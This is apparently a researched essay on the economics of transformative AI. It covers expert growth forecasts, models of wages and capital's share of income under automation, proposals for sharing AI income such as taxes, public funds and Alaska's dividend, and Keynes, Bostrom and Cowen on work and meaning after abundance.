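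Karger and colleagues first turned each person's answers into probability curves. Respondents had given low, middle and high estimates for overall growth and for growth with rapid AI progress, so the researchers could fit a bell curve to each set. For slow and moderate progress, they had only middle estimates, so they merged those two scenarios and worked out the curve that would make each person's answers consistent. For example, an economist who gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, expects 3.3 per cent growth if it happens and expects 2.5 per cent overall must expect about 2.4 per cent if it doesn't. The researchers dropped answers that could not be made consistent. For growth in 2030, they dropped 7 per cent of economists' forecasts, compared with 38 per cent of the public's.

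They then pooled the curves and divided the total variance by asking two things about it: whether it arose within a scenario or between scenarios, and whether it arose within one person's forecast or between people. For economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the shares are:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
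| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts comes from individual economists being very unsure. Nearly all of the rest comes from disagreement about growth in a given scenario, rather than about which scenario will occur. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI. They find the same pattern for every outcome they analysed this way, and among AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

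The figure of 0.3 per cent does not mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of less than 7 per cent, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. The figure is small because of how the method converts disagreement about AI into disagreement about growth. If $p_i$ is the probability that economist $i$ gives to rapid progress, and $m_R$ and $m_S$ are average expected growth with and without it, that part of the variance is

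$$(m_R - m_S)^2 \times \text{variance of } p_i$$

The published results imply that $m_R - m_S$ is about one percentage point and that the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Multiplying $1^2$ by $0.08^2$ gives 0.0064, or 0.3 per cent of the total variance of 2.2. If the economists had expected rapid AI to add ten points to growth instead of one, the same disagreement about AI would have produced a hundred times as much variance, about twice as much as the disagreement about effects.

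Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which this happens. One forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 40 per cent and expects it to bring 8 per cent growth. The second puts it at 10 per cent and expects 6 per cent growth. Without rapid progress, the first expects 2 per cent growth and the second 2.4 per cent. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is makes up 11 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about its effects only 3 per cent. The method can therefore produce Cunningham's answer, but it produces the opposite answer for real economists, largely because most of them think that even rapid AI progress would change growth very little.

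Learning which scenario of technological progress had come true would do little to help the economists predict growth, removing on average about 5 per cent of the variance in their forecasts. If they learned that progress had been rapid, they would become less certain, because their growth forecasts vary more in that scenario than overall.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists what particular policies would do if AI progress were rapid. The median economist expected a large retraining programme to raise labour force participation in 2030 by about 1 percentage point, and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by 2 points. The 3-point gap between those policies is larger than the 2.2-point gap between slow and rapid AI progress. On this outcome, then, economists think a government's decision could matter about as much as four or five years of AI progress, although a fall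 in participation is not obviously bad if people leave work because they can afford to.

### What the scenarios leave open

The headline result also depends on a mismatch in dates. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth question covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. If rapid AI arrived on schedule and growth took off that same year, the question would not cover that growth. The scenario can affect the answer only through progress made before 2030, so we should expect it to explain little.

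The question about 2050 avoids this problem and gives much the same result, with 19.4 per cent of the variance coming from disagreement about effects and 0.3 per cent from disagreement about the scenario. But each scenario specifies the state of AI only in 2030, which leaves the next two decades open. Two economists could assume the same AI in 2030 but expect very different AI by 2045, and the method would count that difference as disagreement about effects. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios about labour force participation grows from 11.6 per cent of the variance in 2030 to 39.7 per cent in 2050.

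The rapid progress scenario also has no upper limit, even for 2030, so one person might imagine AI that only just qualifies while another imagines something far beyond it. Each scenario also bundles research, creative work, office work and robotics, which may not advance together. Karger and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think they are minor, because the written explanations show that people who departed from a scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. That is reassuring about 2030 but less so about 2050, for which respondents had no description of AI to depart from.

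Merging slow and moderate progress probably distorts the result only slightly. Economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half of them giving it a probability between 17 and 60 per cent, and the merger counts that disagreement in the "effects" share. But they expected growth of 2.0 per cent with slow progress and 2.6 per cent with moderate progress, so the misplaced part is perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the variance, still far less than 16 per cent.

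Two features of the questionnaire may have made the answers too similar. Before giving their probabilities, respondents saw the averages from an earlier panel of experts (30 per cent slow, 48 moderate, 22 rapid), which could have drawn their answers towards those figures and reduced the measured disagreement about AI. When they forecast growth, they were shown the historical data, and Karger and colleagues accept that they may have stayed too close to it. After seeing forty years of growth between about 1 and 5 per cent, an economist might be reluctant to forecast 15 per cent.

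The probabilities are forecasts of other people's judgement as well as of AI, because respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would choose in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics complained about how it had described a similar question in another survey.

None of this shows that Cunningham was right. The survey has the better evidence on the narrow point, since its respondents still disagree a great deal about growth when they assume the same description of AI. But it provides little evidence about the argument between Acemoglu and Korinek, because hardly any respondents hold Korinek's view. Karger and colleagues even capped growth at 10 per cent a year when they pooled the forecasts, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance.

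The study is also a survey of beliefs. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished it. Weighting the economists by experience and region made little difference, but weighting can't correct for a mistaken view that most economists share.

### The scenarios in December 2026

AI has already exceeded parts of the slow scenario for the end of 2030, which is still four years away. In that scenario, AI rarely finds workable new solutions to difficult problems, and people make nearly all the breakthroughs. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The scenario also has AI handling half of eight-hour freelance software jobs, but agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

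Other abilities are further behind. In the moderate-progress scenario, executives can hand over operational projects that last several days, including the suppliers and the budget. In Epoch AI's trial in November, no model met the standard for an employee on any task. A mathematical proof is also no evidence that a robot can load the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel choosing a scenario today would have to weigh AI's performance in research, which in places fits the moderate scenario or better, against its performance in office work, which often fits the slow one. The panel's choice would depend on which abilities its members thought mattered most, which is partly a judgement about economics.

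Expectations about AI seem to have risen while expectations about growth have not. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group it surveys repeatedly. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the figure in the main survey. Growth forecasts were about the same as in the main survey, at 2.5 per cent overall and 3.0 per cent with rapid progress. The two surveys covered mostly different people, so the comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind.

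The computer scientists on the panel expected 5.0 per cent growth by 2030 if AI advanced rapidly, and a quarter of them expected more than 9 per cent. They had read the same description of AI as the economists. They may have disagreed about its effects because they know less about how economies absorb technology, or they may have disagreed about the technology itself because they pictured a more powerful machine. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

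The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a later wave in June, in which forecasts depended heavily on the ability in question. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert's date for AI that beats the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, assuming it comes this century.

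The panel's forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also suggest that, if AI progresses rapidly, growth in other advanced economies could double, for example from 2 to 4 per cent a year.

### Cunningham's second look

In *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft from 2026, Cunningham asks what would happen if machines could do every task that any person can, including physical work through robots. He thinks the world would "go bananas", but writes that he knows smart people who seem to think we could have AGI without that happening, and names the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He thus partly retreats from his 2025 claim by allowing that people may disagree about effects, though he isn't sure how much of the disagreement is only about what "AGI" means.

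His argument is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the United States has 100 million AI workers in 2030, each as good as a person, and their number doubles every year. The American labour force is about 170 million, so the combined workforce grows from 270 million to 370 million in the first year, a rise of 37 per cent. In a standard model where labour receives two thirds of income and capital stays fixed, output rises by about 23 per cent. Later, when AI workers vastly outnumber people, the whole workforce doubles every year and output rises by 59 per cent. (The draft gives this last figure as a third, which seems to be a slip.) New capital and faster research would add to this growth until land, energy or minerals ran short.

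The 100 million comes from the number of advanced AI chips that may exist by then, assuming that one chip can do the work of one person. That assumption is a guess about how much computing power the work takes, and so about capability, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If it took ten chips to do one person's work, an annual doubling would make up the difference in a little over three years.

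Slow diffusion does not keep growth at ordinary rates in this calculation either. Cunningham supposes that the economy closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, so that half of any gap would remain after twenty years. If potential output doubles annually, actual output would be 4 per cent above its starting level after one year, 14 per cent after two, and nearly triple after five. Long delays hold back growth much less when potential output keeps doubling than when it rises once and then stops, as in most historical cases.

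The weak point in Cunningham's argument is the premise that AI workers and people are interchangeable. He says that if any bottleneck remained, we would not yet have AGI as he defines it. His definition therefore assumes much of what economists would expect him to argue for. When Clancy and Besiroglu debated explosive growth in *The Great Inflection*, they considered AI that could do *most* of the cognitive work now reserved for people, so Clancy could argue that the remaining tasks, along with slow experiments and regulation, would hold growth back. A forecaster could accept all of Cunningham's arithmetic and still agree with Clancy about any AI likely to exist soon.

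Cunningham reads the survey's rapid scenario as close to his own definition, so he finds the economists' forecast of 3.5 per cent growth very hard to understand. Some people told him that such AI might either raise or lower GDP, which would make a modest middle estimate reasonable. He replies that the economists' ranges should then reach much lower, but their low-end forecasts were higher assuming rapid AI than without that assumption. He is right about 2030, for which the median low-end forecast was 1.2 per cent with rapid AI and 1.0 per cent without assuming it. The economists are less certain when they assume rapid AI, but mostly about how much it would raise growth.

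Cunningham also considers whether people will keep paying extra for human teachers and therapists, even if machines do the job as well. He doubts it, because for two hundred years people have been replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings. If he is wrong, he thinks workers' share of income would change, but the output of everything else would still keep doubling.

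## If machines can do most of the work, who receives the income?

Cunningham calculates the output of an economy full of AI workers, but not who would receive it. Somebody owns each AI worker, or the chips it runs on, and collects what it earns. Everyone else has wages, if people still want their work, and whatever the owners or the government give them. Capability strongly influences how income is divided between work and ownership, but has much less influence on who the owners are.

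### When machines raise wages and when they lower them

Korinek and Stiglitz describe two main ways that worker-replacing technology affects inequality. Innovators may earn a surplus, for instance because a patent lets them charge far more than their machines cost to run. The technology also changes what other people's labour and property can earn, even if innovators make no unusual profit.

Wages can move in either direction. Take an invented economy in which output depends on the number of workers, $N$, and on the amount of land, buildings and equipment they have to work with, $K$:

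$$Y = \sqrt{K \times N}$$

The economy starts with 1,000 people and 1,000 units of $K$. If markets are competitive, half of the output goes to the workers and half to the owners of $K$. A robot does the same work as a person, and its owner receives the same pay a person would.

| Change | Output | Wages of the people | Income of the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Four times as much land, buildings and equipment | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
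| 3,000 robots | 2,000 | 250 | 1,750 |
| 3,000 robots and four times as much of everything else | 4,000 | 500 | 3,500 |

Adding equipment doubles output and wages, because each person has more to work with. Adding only robots also doubles output, but people then have to share the same land and buildings with the robots, and human wages fall by half. If land, buildings and equipment then catch up with the robots, wages return to their original level. They stay there however large the economy becomes, as long as the robots and everything else grow at the same rate.

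So someone who knew only that output had doubled could not tell whether people were earning 1,000 or 250. The example also assumes that a robot can do everything a person can. If some essential task still needed people, wages could keep rising, because extra machines would make that task more valuable.

### Wages after AGI in Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies a more complex economy with many kinds of work. He assumes that computers, including those that control robots, can eventually do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Copying human skill always takes some computing power, though, so it never becomes free.

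He separates bottlenecks, which probably include energy and scientific research, from supplementary work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, which people value but which doesn't have to expand for the economy to keep growing. Firms eventually automate every bottleneck, because any left to people would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work, because the computing power that could replace them is worth more elsewhere.

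This puts a ceiling on long-run pay:

$$\text{wage} \le A \times c$$

Here $c$ is the computing power needed to copy a worker's most demanding task, and $A$ is the value of what one unit of computing power could produce elsewhere. If copying a year of an engineer's work took 50 units, and each unit could produce $2,000 of output elsewhere, no firm would pay the engineer more than $100,000. In the long run $c$ and $A$ level off, so wages stop rising. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero even though wages do not.

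Labour's share of income need not fall soon after AGI arrives. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second for a human brain and about $10^{21}$ for all the world's computers, a 2023 figure. Even on the lowest estimate, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the computing power of those computers. If AGI needed as much computing power as a brain to do a person's work, people would still earn most of the income for some time after someone discovered how to build it. If it needed a thousandth as much, the shift would come far sooner. Restrepo's upper limit for computers is $10^{54}$ operations a second, at which point labour's share would be too small to measure.

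He also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. To prove this, he imagines sending 1 per cent of workers to a zone without AGI, where they work as they used to and produce 1 per cent of what all workers earned in the old economy. If that were more than what they earn in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as well as it can. So they must earn at least that much in the AGI economy.

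The proof fails if the people in the zone need something scarce that the AI economy also uses, such as land. That is why wages fall from 500 to 250 when the invented economy adds only robots. Combined income from wages, land, buildings and equipment still rises, from 1,000 to 1,250, and Restrepo notes that in his model, too, total income excluding that of computing power rises. People who own nothing but their ability to work are worse off.

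Particular workers can also suffer heavy losses that a total does not show. If computing power is the scarce ingredient, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. But if computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly eliminate a task. Workers who lose their last remaining task this way take a sudden pay cut, because their pay had reflected how hard they were to replace. Other workers may earn unusually high wages until their own tasks are automated.

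### Trammell and Patel on inequality without limit

Restrepo's model doesn't specify who the owners are. Trammell and Patel (2025) take up that question in *Capital in the 22nd Century* and conclude that inequality would keep growing unless governments stopped it. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the fortunes of the rich tend to grow faster than everyone else's because the rich save more and earn better returns.

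Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, extra hammers are worth less and labour is worth more. So when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered the return on it and raised wages, which limited the damage to equality. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view of the American economy. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make everything or a close substitute for it. Capital can then produce without workers, so accumulating more of it no longer raises labour's share, and nearly all income goes to owners.

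Ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies, Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9, since the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the shares and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in cheap homes, which contribute nothing to an automated economy.

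If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn a return of 10 per cent a year. One saves half its income and the other a fifth, so their fortunes grow by 5 and 2 per cent a year. After a century, the first family is 18 times as rich as the second.

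Returns differ as well, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and only founders, employees and large investors can buy in. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 per cent now. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment for underused workers to operate.

The less thrifty family in the example is still seven times richer than it was. Trammell and Patel's conclusion is about relative wealth, so almost everyone who owns something could still gain. But roughly 25 per cent of Americans have nothing to compound, because they have no wealth or owe more than they own.

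The conclusion also depends on fortunes surviving for generations without being lost to war, confiscation or heirs who spend everything. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast a much less extreme outcome, with the richest tenth of Americans holding 80 per cent of wealth in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly.

### What other economists replied

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, the share can reach that level only if capital keeps growing faster than labour income forever. Investors will keep adding capital at that rate only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its depreciation and reward them for waiting.

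Fast progress makes this harder because it makes existing machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, the return before depreciation has to stay above 33 per cent however many machines already exist. Every hundred robots would have to produce at least 33 robots' worth of output a year, without ever running short of land, energy or customers. If output ever fell below that level, capital's share might stop rising at 70 or 80 per cent.

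Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone does not take labour's share of income to zero. But even if capital's share stopped rising at 80 per cent, it would be well above its historical range of 20 to 40 per cent, and most people would depend far more than they do now on what they own or are given.

Another answer is that people may still want humans to provide some things. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent today, as food became cheap and people spent the money they saved on other things. Imas thinks teaching, nursing, hospitality and crafts could gain in the same way when machines make everything else cheap.

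Imas draws partly on an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21 per cent to one made with AI. He claims only that labour's share of income will remain substantial, not that it will stay where it is. A premium on art prints is weak evidence for the whole economy, and he has called for much better data on what people would pay to keep a human involved.

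Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how little taste for human services this reply needs. Let a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods, $K$, and human services, $L$, be

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

In this example, machine goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. The supply of human services stays at 1 because the number of people is limited. When the supply of machine goods is also 1, human services take about 9 per cent of spending. When it is 5, they take 52 per cent, and when it is 10, they take almost 99 per cent, because machine goods are then so plentiful that another one is worth next to nothing.

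Even so, Trammell expects labour's share to fall, partly because people keep getting new machine-made goods instead of tiring of them as the formula assumes. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses and yogurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers, but later generations bought cars, films and computers. Time is also limited, so someone with extraordinary machine-made entertainment at home might skip a mediocre concert even if it were free. And companies may always want more of what they use to compete with each other, such as lawyers and advertising.

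On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell agreed that labour's share of income could either stay high or fall. Another concern discussed there was that money could drain out of the human economy, because people will spend some of their income on machine-made goods, while machines and the firms that run them have no preference for human baristas. Even if labour's share did stay high, most of it might go to a few famous performers, and everyone else's wages would then matter as little as in Trammell and Patel's original argument.

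### Taxes, public funds and private shares

Governments could share the income from machines by taxing the owners and paying everyone a basic income, by owning part of the capital through a public fund, or by helping households to own it themselves. In any one year, all three can yield the same amount. Suppose 90 per cent of national income goes to capital. A 20 per cent tax on that income would raise 18 per cent of national income, and a public fund that owned a fifth of all capital would collect the same amount. If households owned that fifth in equal shares instead, they would receive that amount directly, as dividends.

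The main difficulty with taxing capital is that it can move abroad. Imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor puts all new money into the other. With returns of 5 per cent, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after about a decade. With returns of 100 per cent, which Trammell and Patel think a robot economy might offer, it takes a year. Today a factory also has to be near skilled workers, but a robot factory could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore want an international agreement on taxing capital, though they admit it would be hard to get. A tax on land would avoid the problem, but all natural resources together earn only about 5 per cent of world income.

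Albrecht objects that a tax on capital can hurt workers even if every country adopts it. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax, and the government takes half, a machine has to earn 10 per cent before anyone will pay for it. Machines that would have earned 7 per cent do not get built, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. This is a serious problem while wages still matter. But workers who lose wages may receive the tax revenue, so they could gain overall.

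How high the tax has to be depends on its purpose. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would equal everything the economy used to produce, so a low tax could keep everybody comfortable. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that would be enough, and he doesn't mind if other people are vastly richer. Trammell and Patel want to prevent extreme concentration of wealth because it can turn into political power. That would take a much higher tax, which they accept would slow growth.

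They have since added that a flat tax on consumption, with equal payments to everyone, would avoid this cost in a fully automated economy. Taxing spending at the same rate every year gives people no reason to save less, and the tax can't discourage work because machines do all of it. This comes close to the costless transfer in the second welfare theorem. But since everyone pays the same rate, the tax would not stop the largest fortunes from growing further ahead of the rest.

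A public fund gives the government votes in companies as well as money. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that governments manage AI as a commons. State ownership would not require central planning, because AI managers could run competing firms on the state's behalf. But state ownership would give whoever controls the state enormous economic power.

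Private shares spread that power more widely. If the government took 10 per cent of every shareholder's stock and divided it equally among American households, the poorest half would own about 6 per cent of the market instead of 1 per cent. The richest 1 per cent would still own 49 per cent. Households that sold their shares and spent the money might never earn enough to buy them back in an economy without jobs. Trammell and Patel therefore consider a limit on how fast people may spend their capital, along with a grant for every baby and easier ways for small savers to invest in fast-growing firms.

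### Alaska's oil dividend

In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the trans-Alaska pipeline, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the royalties from oil and other minerals into a public fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property, and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. By 2025 it held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people.

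Alaska's first dividend was $1,000. The dividend was $3,284 for 2022 but $1,000 again for 2025, worth less than a third of the first one after inflation. These sums help a family but can't replace a wage. To pay each resident $20,000 a year from a 4 per cent return, the fund would need $500,000 per person, nearly five times what it has. At a 20 per cent return, it would need $100,000 per person. If AI raised returns that much, a fund about the size of Alaska's today could pay every resident $20,000 a year, provided it owned the assets earning those returns.

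Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's Permanent Fund but not the annual dividend paid to residents. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Even a popular payment from a publicly owned fund therefore depends on politicians who still need the public's approval.

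Alaska also had the advantage of owning the oil. A government that wants a fifth of all AI capital would have to buy it, collect taxes in the form of shares, or demand a stake in return for something such as land or electricity. Buying is easier before the shares become expensive. A country with no AI industry could also buy shares abroad, as Norway invests its oil money entirely in foreign assets.

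### Can sharing wait until after the technology?

Alaskans agreed on their rule before most of the money arrived, when the state needed their votes and companies needed their labour. Two works from 2025 argue that people who wait until after AGI to agree on such a rule may no longer have that bargaining power.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* after the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a selfish reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them, and oil revenue removes much of that reason. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the series, argues that the problem goes beyond differences in wealth, because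 replacing labour with machines also weakens the incentive to care about people in general and makes those who already hold power harder to remove.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to states and culture. People influence a state partly by voting and partly because it needs them as officials, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI takes over those roles one at a time, people could lose this influence without any AI system seizing power, even though each replacement may look sensible. Companies and states that rely less on people have less reason to serve them, and can use their own influence to weaken the laws that protect people's remaining power.

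People keep their votes when they lose their jobs, so they may still be able to secure a share of the income. Pensioners earn little and still receive large transfers in most rich democracies. However, they live among working relatives who expect to grow old, and the state still needs those relatives. Nobody has seen what voters can obtain from a state that needs hardly any of them. Norway is better evidence that votes could be enough, since it still shared wealth widely after finding oil. But it was already a democracy by then, and oil wells do not replace police officers or civil servants.

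Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings. They also argue that people could retain power without being useful, because power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. AI might put dangerous weapons within reach of many people, and a society might find a milder way to give everyone enough power to demand a say.

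Kulveit replied in a comment under the essay that engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If ordinary people were that dangerous, a self-interested state would also have reason to watch them closely or reduce their number. He added that humans may not keep most of the capital, because AI systems would be better at spotting and buying new kinds of it. Zvi Mowshowitz also questions why property rights should survive such a change. These objections undermine Trammell and Patel's forecast that the heirs of today's rich will own nearly everything, but they also make it riskier to rely on taxing those heirs later.

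Sharing may still be possible after AGI. The incentives to share would change, but institutions with strong habits or legal protection may last long after their original incentives have gone. Securing democracy or buying shares for the public at an affordable price, however, would be much harder to do late than changing a tax rate.

Trouble may also come well before full automation. The guests on Patel's podcast discussed a "messy middle" in which AI replaces many people without making the economy much richer. If an AI system does the work of a $200,000 engineer for $195,000, the employer saves only $5,000. The other $195,000 may be profit for the AI company, which a government could tax to compensate the engineer. But if it goes on chips and electricity, almost nothing is left for compensation. Trammell thought this was possible but unlikely to last, because technology that could replace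 so many workers would probably also make the economy grow fast.

Imas worried more about slow job losses than sudden ones. A quick rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points becomes a national emergency, and governments showed during the pandemic that they can send out money fast. Automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators over about twenty years without causing such an emergency, and many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work. If AI spreads in that way, voters may not demand a new system for sharing income until many of them are already worse off.

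### The "We Must Act Now" statement

Some economists who disagree most about AI agree that preparation should start now. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), released on July 13, announced a short statement with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. Daron Acemoglu signed it despite his low forecasts, as did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, *‘We are driving in the fog’*, 2026).

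The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It lists large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible effects. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

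It does not propose a tax, a fund or any other way of sharing income, and this omission probably helped it attract so many signatures. Agrawal said in the announcement that whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth is "not predetermined" and depends on how people redesign political and economic systems.

Trammell and Patel doubt that steering AI towards complementing workers can succeed for long. If machines that fully replace people are possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, and the incentive to build them will keep growing. Steering might still delay these machines by years. A government could use those years to buy shares, negotiate tax treaties and write a dividend into its constitution, while it still needs its citizens to work.

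## Does abundance settle how people live?

Suppose a government buys those shares in time and everyone ends up with a comfortable income from the machines. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that people would then face the more lasting problem of learning to use their freedom "wisely and agreeably and well". He believed that human beings had evolved, with all their deepest instincts, for the struggle to survive, so winning it would deprive them of their traditional purpose, a change he thought of "with dread".

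His evidence was thin. He pointed to the rich of his day, most of whom he thought had made a mess of their leisure, and to the wives of prosperous men, who no longer had to cook and clean but could find nothing more amusing to do. Most careers were closed to those women, so their unhappiness may have come more from that exclusion than from having free time.

### Which half of Keynes's forecast came true

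Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher by 2030. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year, and British output per person has grown by an amount within his range. He also suggested that people might share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mostly because they would be discontented with no work at all.

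Working hours have fallen much less than that. Figures from AIER, an American economic research institute, imply a British working week of about 46.5 hours around 1930. Weekly leisure has since grown by about half as much as Keynes expected, which would put the week at roughly 31 hours now. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, notes that a 70-hour week was once common and that the average in France and Spain is now around 35.

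People could have had a 15-hour week. If British output per person is about four and a half times its 1930 level on a 31-hour week, a 15-hour week at the same hourly output would still give people a little over twice the income of 1930. Keynes gave one reason they might refuse it when he argued that people could satisfy their absolute needs, but that their desire to be better off than their neighbours might have no limit.

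People did gain a great deal of leisure over their lifetimes. Crafts (2022), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that the hours a British person could expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work at home over a lifetime grew by 58 per cent between 1931 and 2011, more than Keynes's forecast implied. Most of the gain came from living longer and retiring for longer. The need to save for a long retirement also gives people a reason to work more than fifteen hours a week beforehand.

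Another explanation puts more weight on who received the productivity gains. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, the well-off took most of them after the 1980s, when hours also stopped falling. If so, many workers never had the choice Keynes imagined. Differences between rich countries also suggest that technology only loosely determines working hours. OECD estimates for 2022 put the average worker's year at about 1,340 hours in Germany and 1,800 in the United States, a gap of more than eleven 40-hour weeks between countries with much the same technology.

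### Bostrom's solved world and Cowen's exhausting one

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further than Keynes by assuming that technology has become about as good as it can get and that politics has gone well too, so nobody is poor or oppressed. He then considers what people would do in such a "solved world".

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, and it is the smaller part of the difficulty. People could still bring up children, keep fit or choose presents for their friends. Under deep redundancy, machines could also bring up children and choose presents better than people can, and a drug might replace exercise. A parent who believes a robot would do a better job has lost one reason for looking after the child, though perhaps not the most important one.

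Bostrom thinks people would still have a good deal to live for. They could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that no person or machine could reach for them, such as climbing a mountain on foot. Friendships and traditions would give them other purposes that nobody else could fulfill, such as attending the wedding of a friend who wants them there.

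The book makes a good case that people could still wonder what to live for after technology and government had both succeeded, so the question of purpose is logically separable. But Bostrom assumes the economic and political success, so the book provides no evidence that people would ever face that question in isolation. Capability also affects the answer. Technology that made people redundant might also let them alter their own moods. Boredom would then be a technical problem, though whether a life without boredom was a good one would still be a philosophical question.

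In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind on July 8, 2026, Tyler Cowen predicted that people will have the opposite trouble for a long time, "a surfeit of meaning", because they will have to rebuild nearly all their institutions, from charities and film studios to governments. He expects AI to spread in less than the forty years that electricity took, but in much more than a year or two.

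Cowen also expects people to work harder at first, because anyone who learns to use AI early gets a large advantage, dog trainers as well as programmers. The leisure would come later, as a longer retirement, which continues the pattern Crafts found. Cowen does not promise that the rebuilding will go well. He gives the example of Buffalo, New York, where he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and those from after the war horrible.

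Cowen and Bostrom are describing different periods, so they could both be right. But Cowen's evidence comes largely from his own schedule and the people he meets, such as a 15-year-old who has terrible grades and a company built on AI agents. We can learn less from it about the well-paid professionals who he suggests may lose their place in the next 20 to 25 years. Their lives would certainly be dramatic, but people can be busy because they fear falling behind and still not find much purpose in it.

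### People with money and no job

Hassabis ranks meaning as a harder problem than distribution. To test that, researchers would want to observe people who have plenty of money in a society where nobody needs to work. No such society exists, but several kinds of research separate income from work to some extent.

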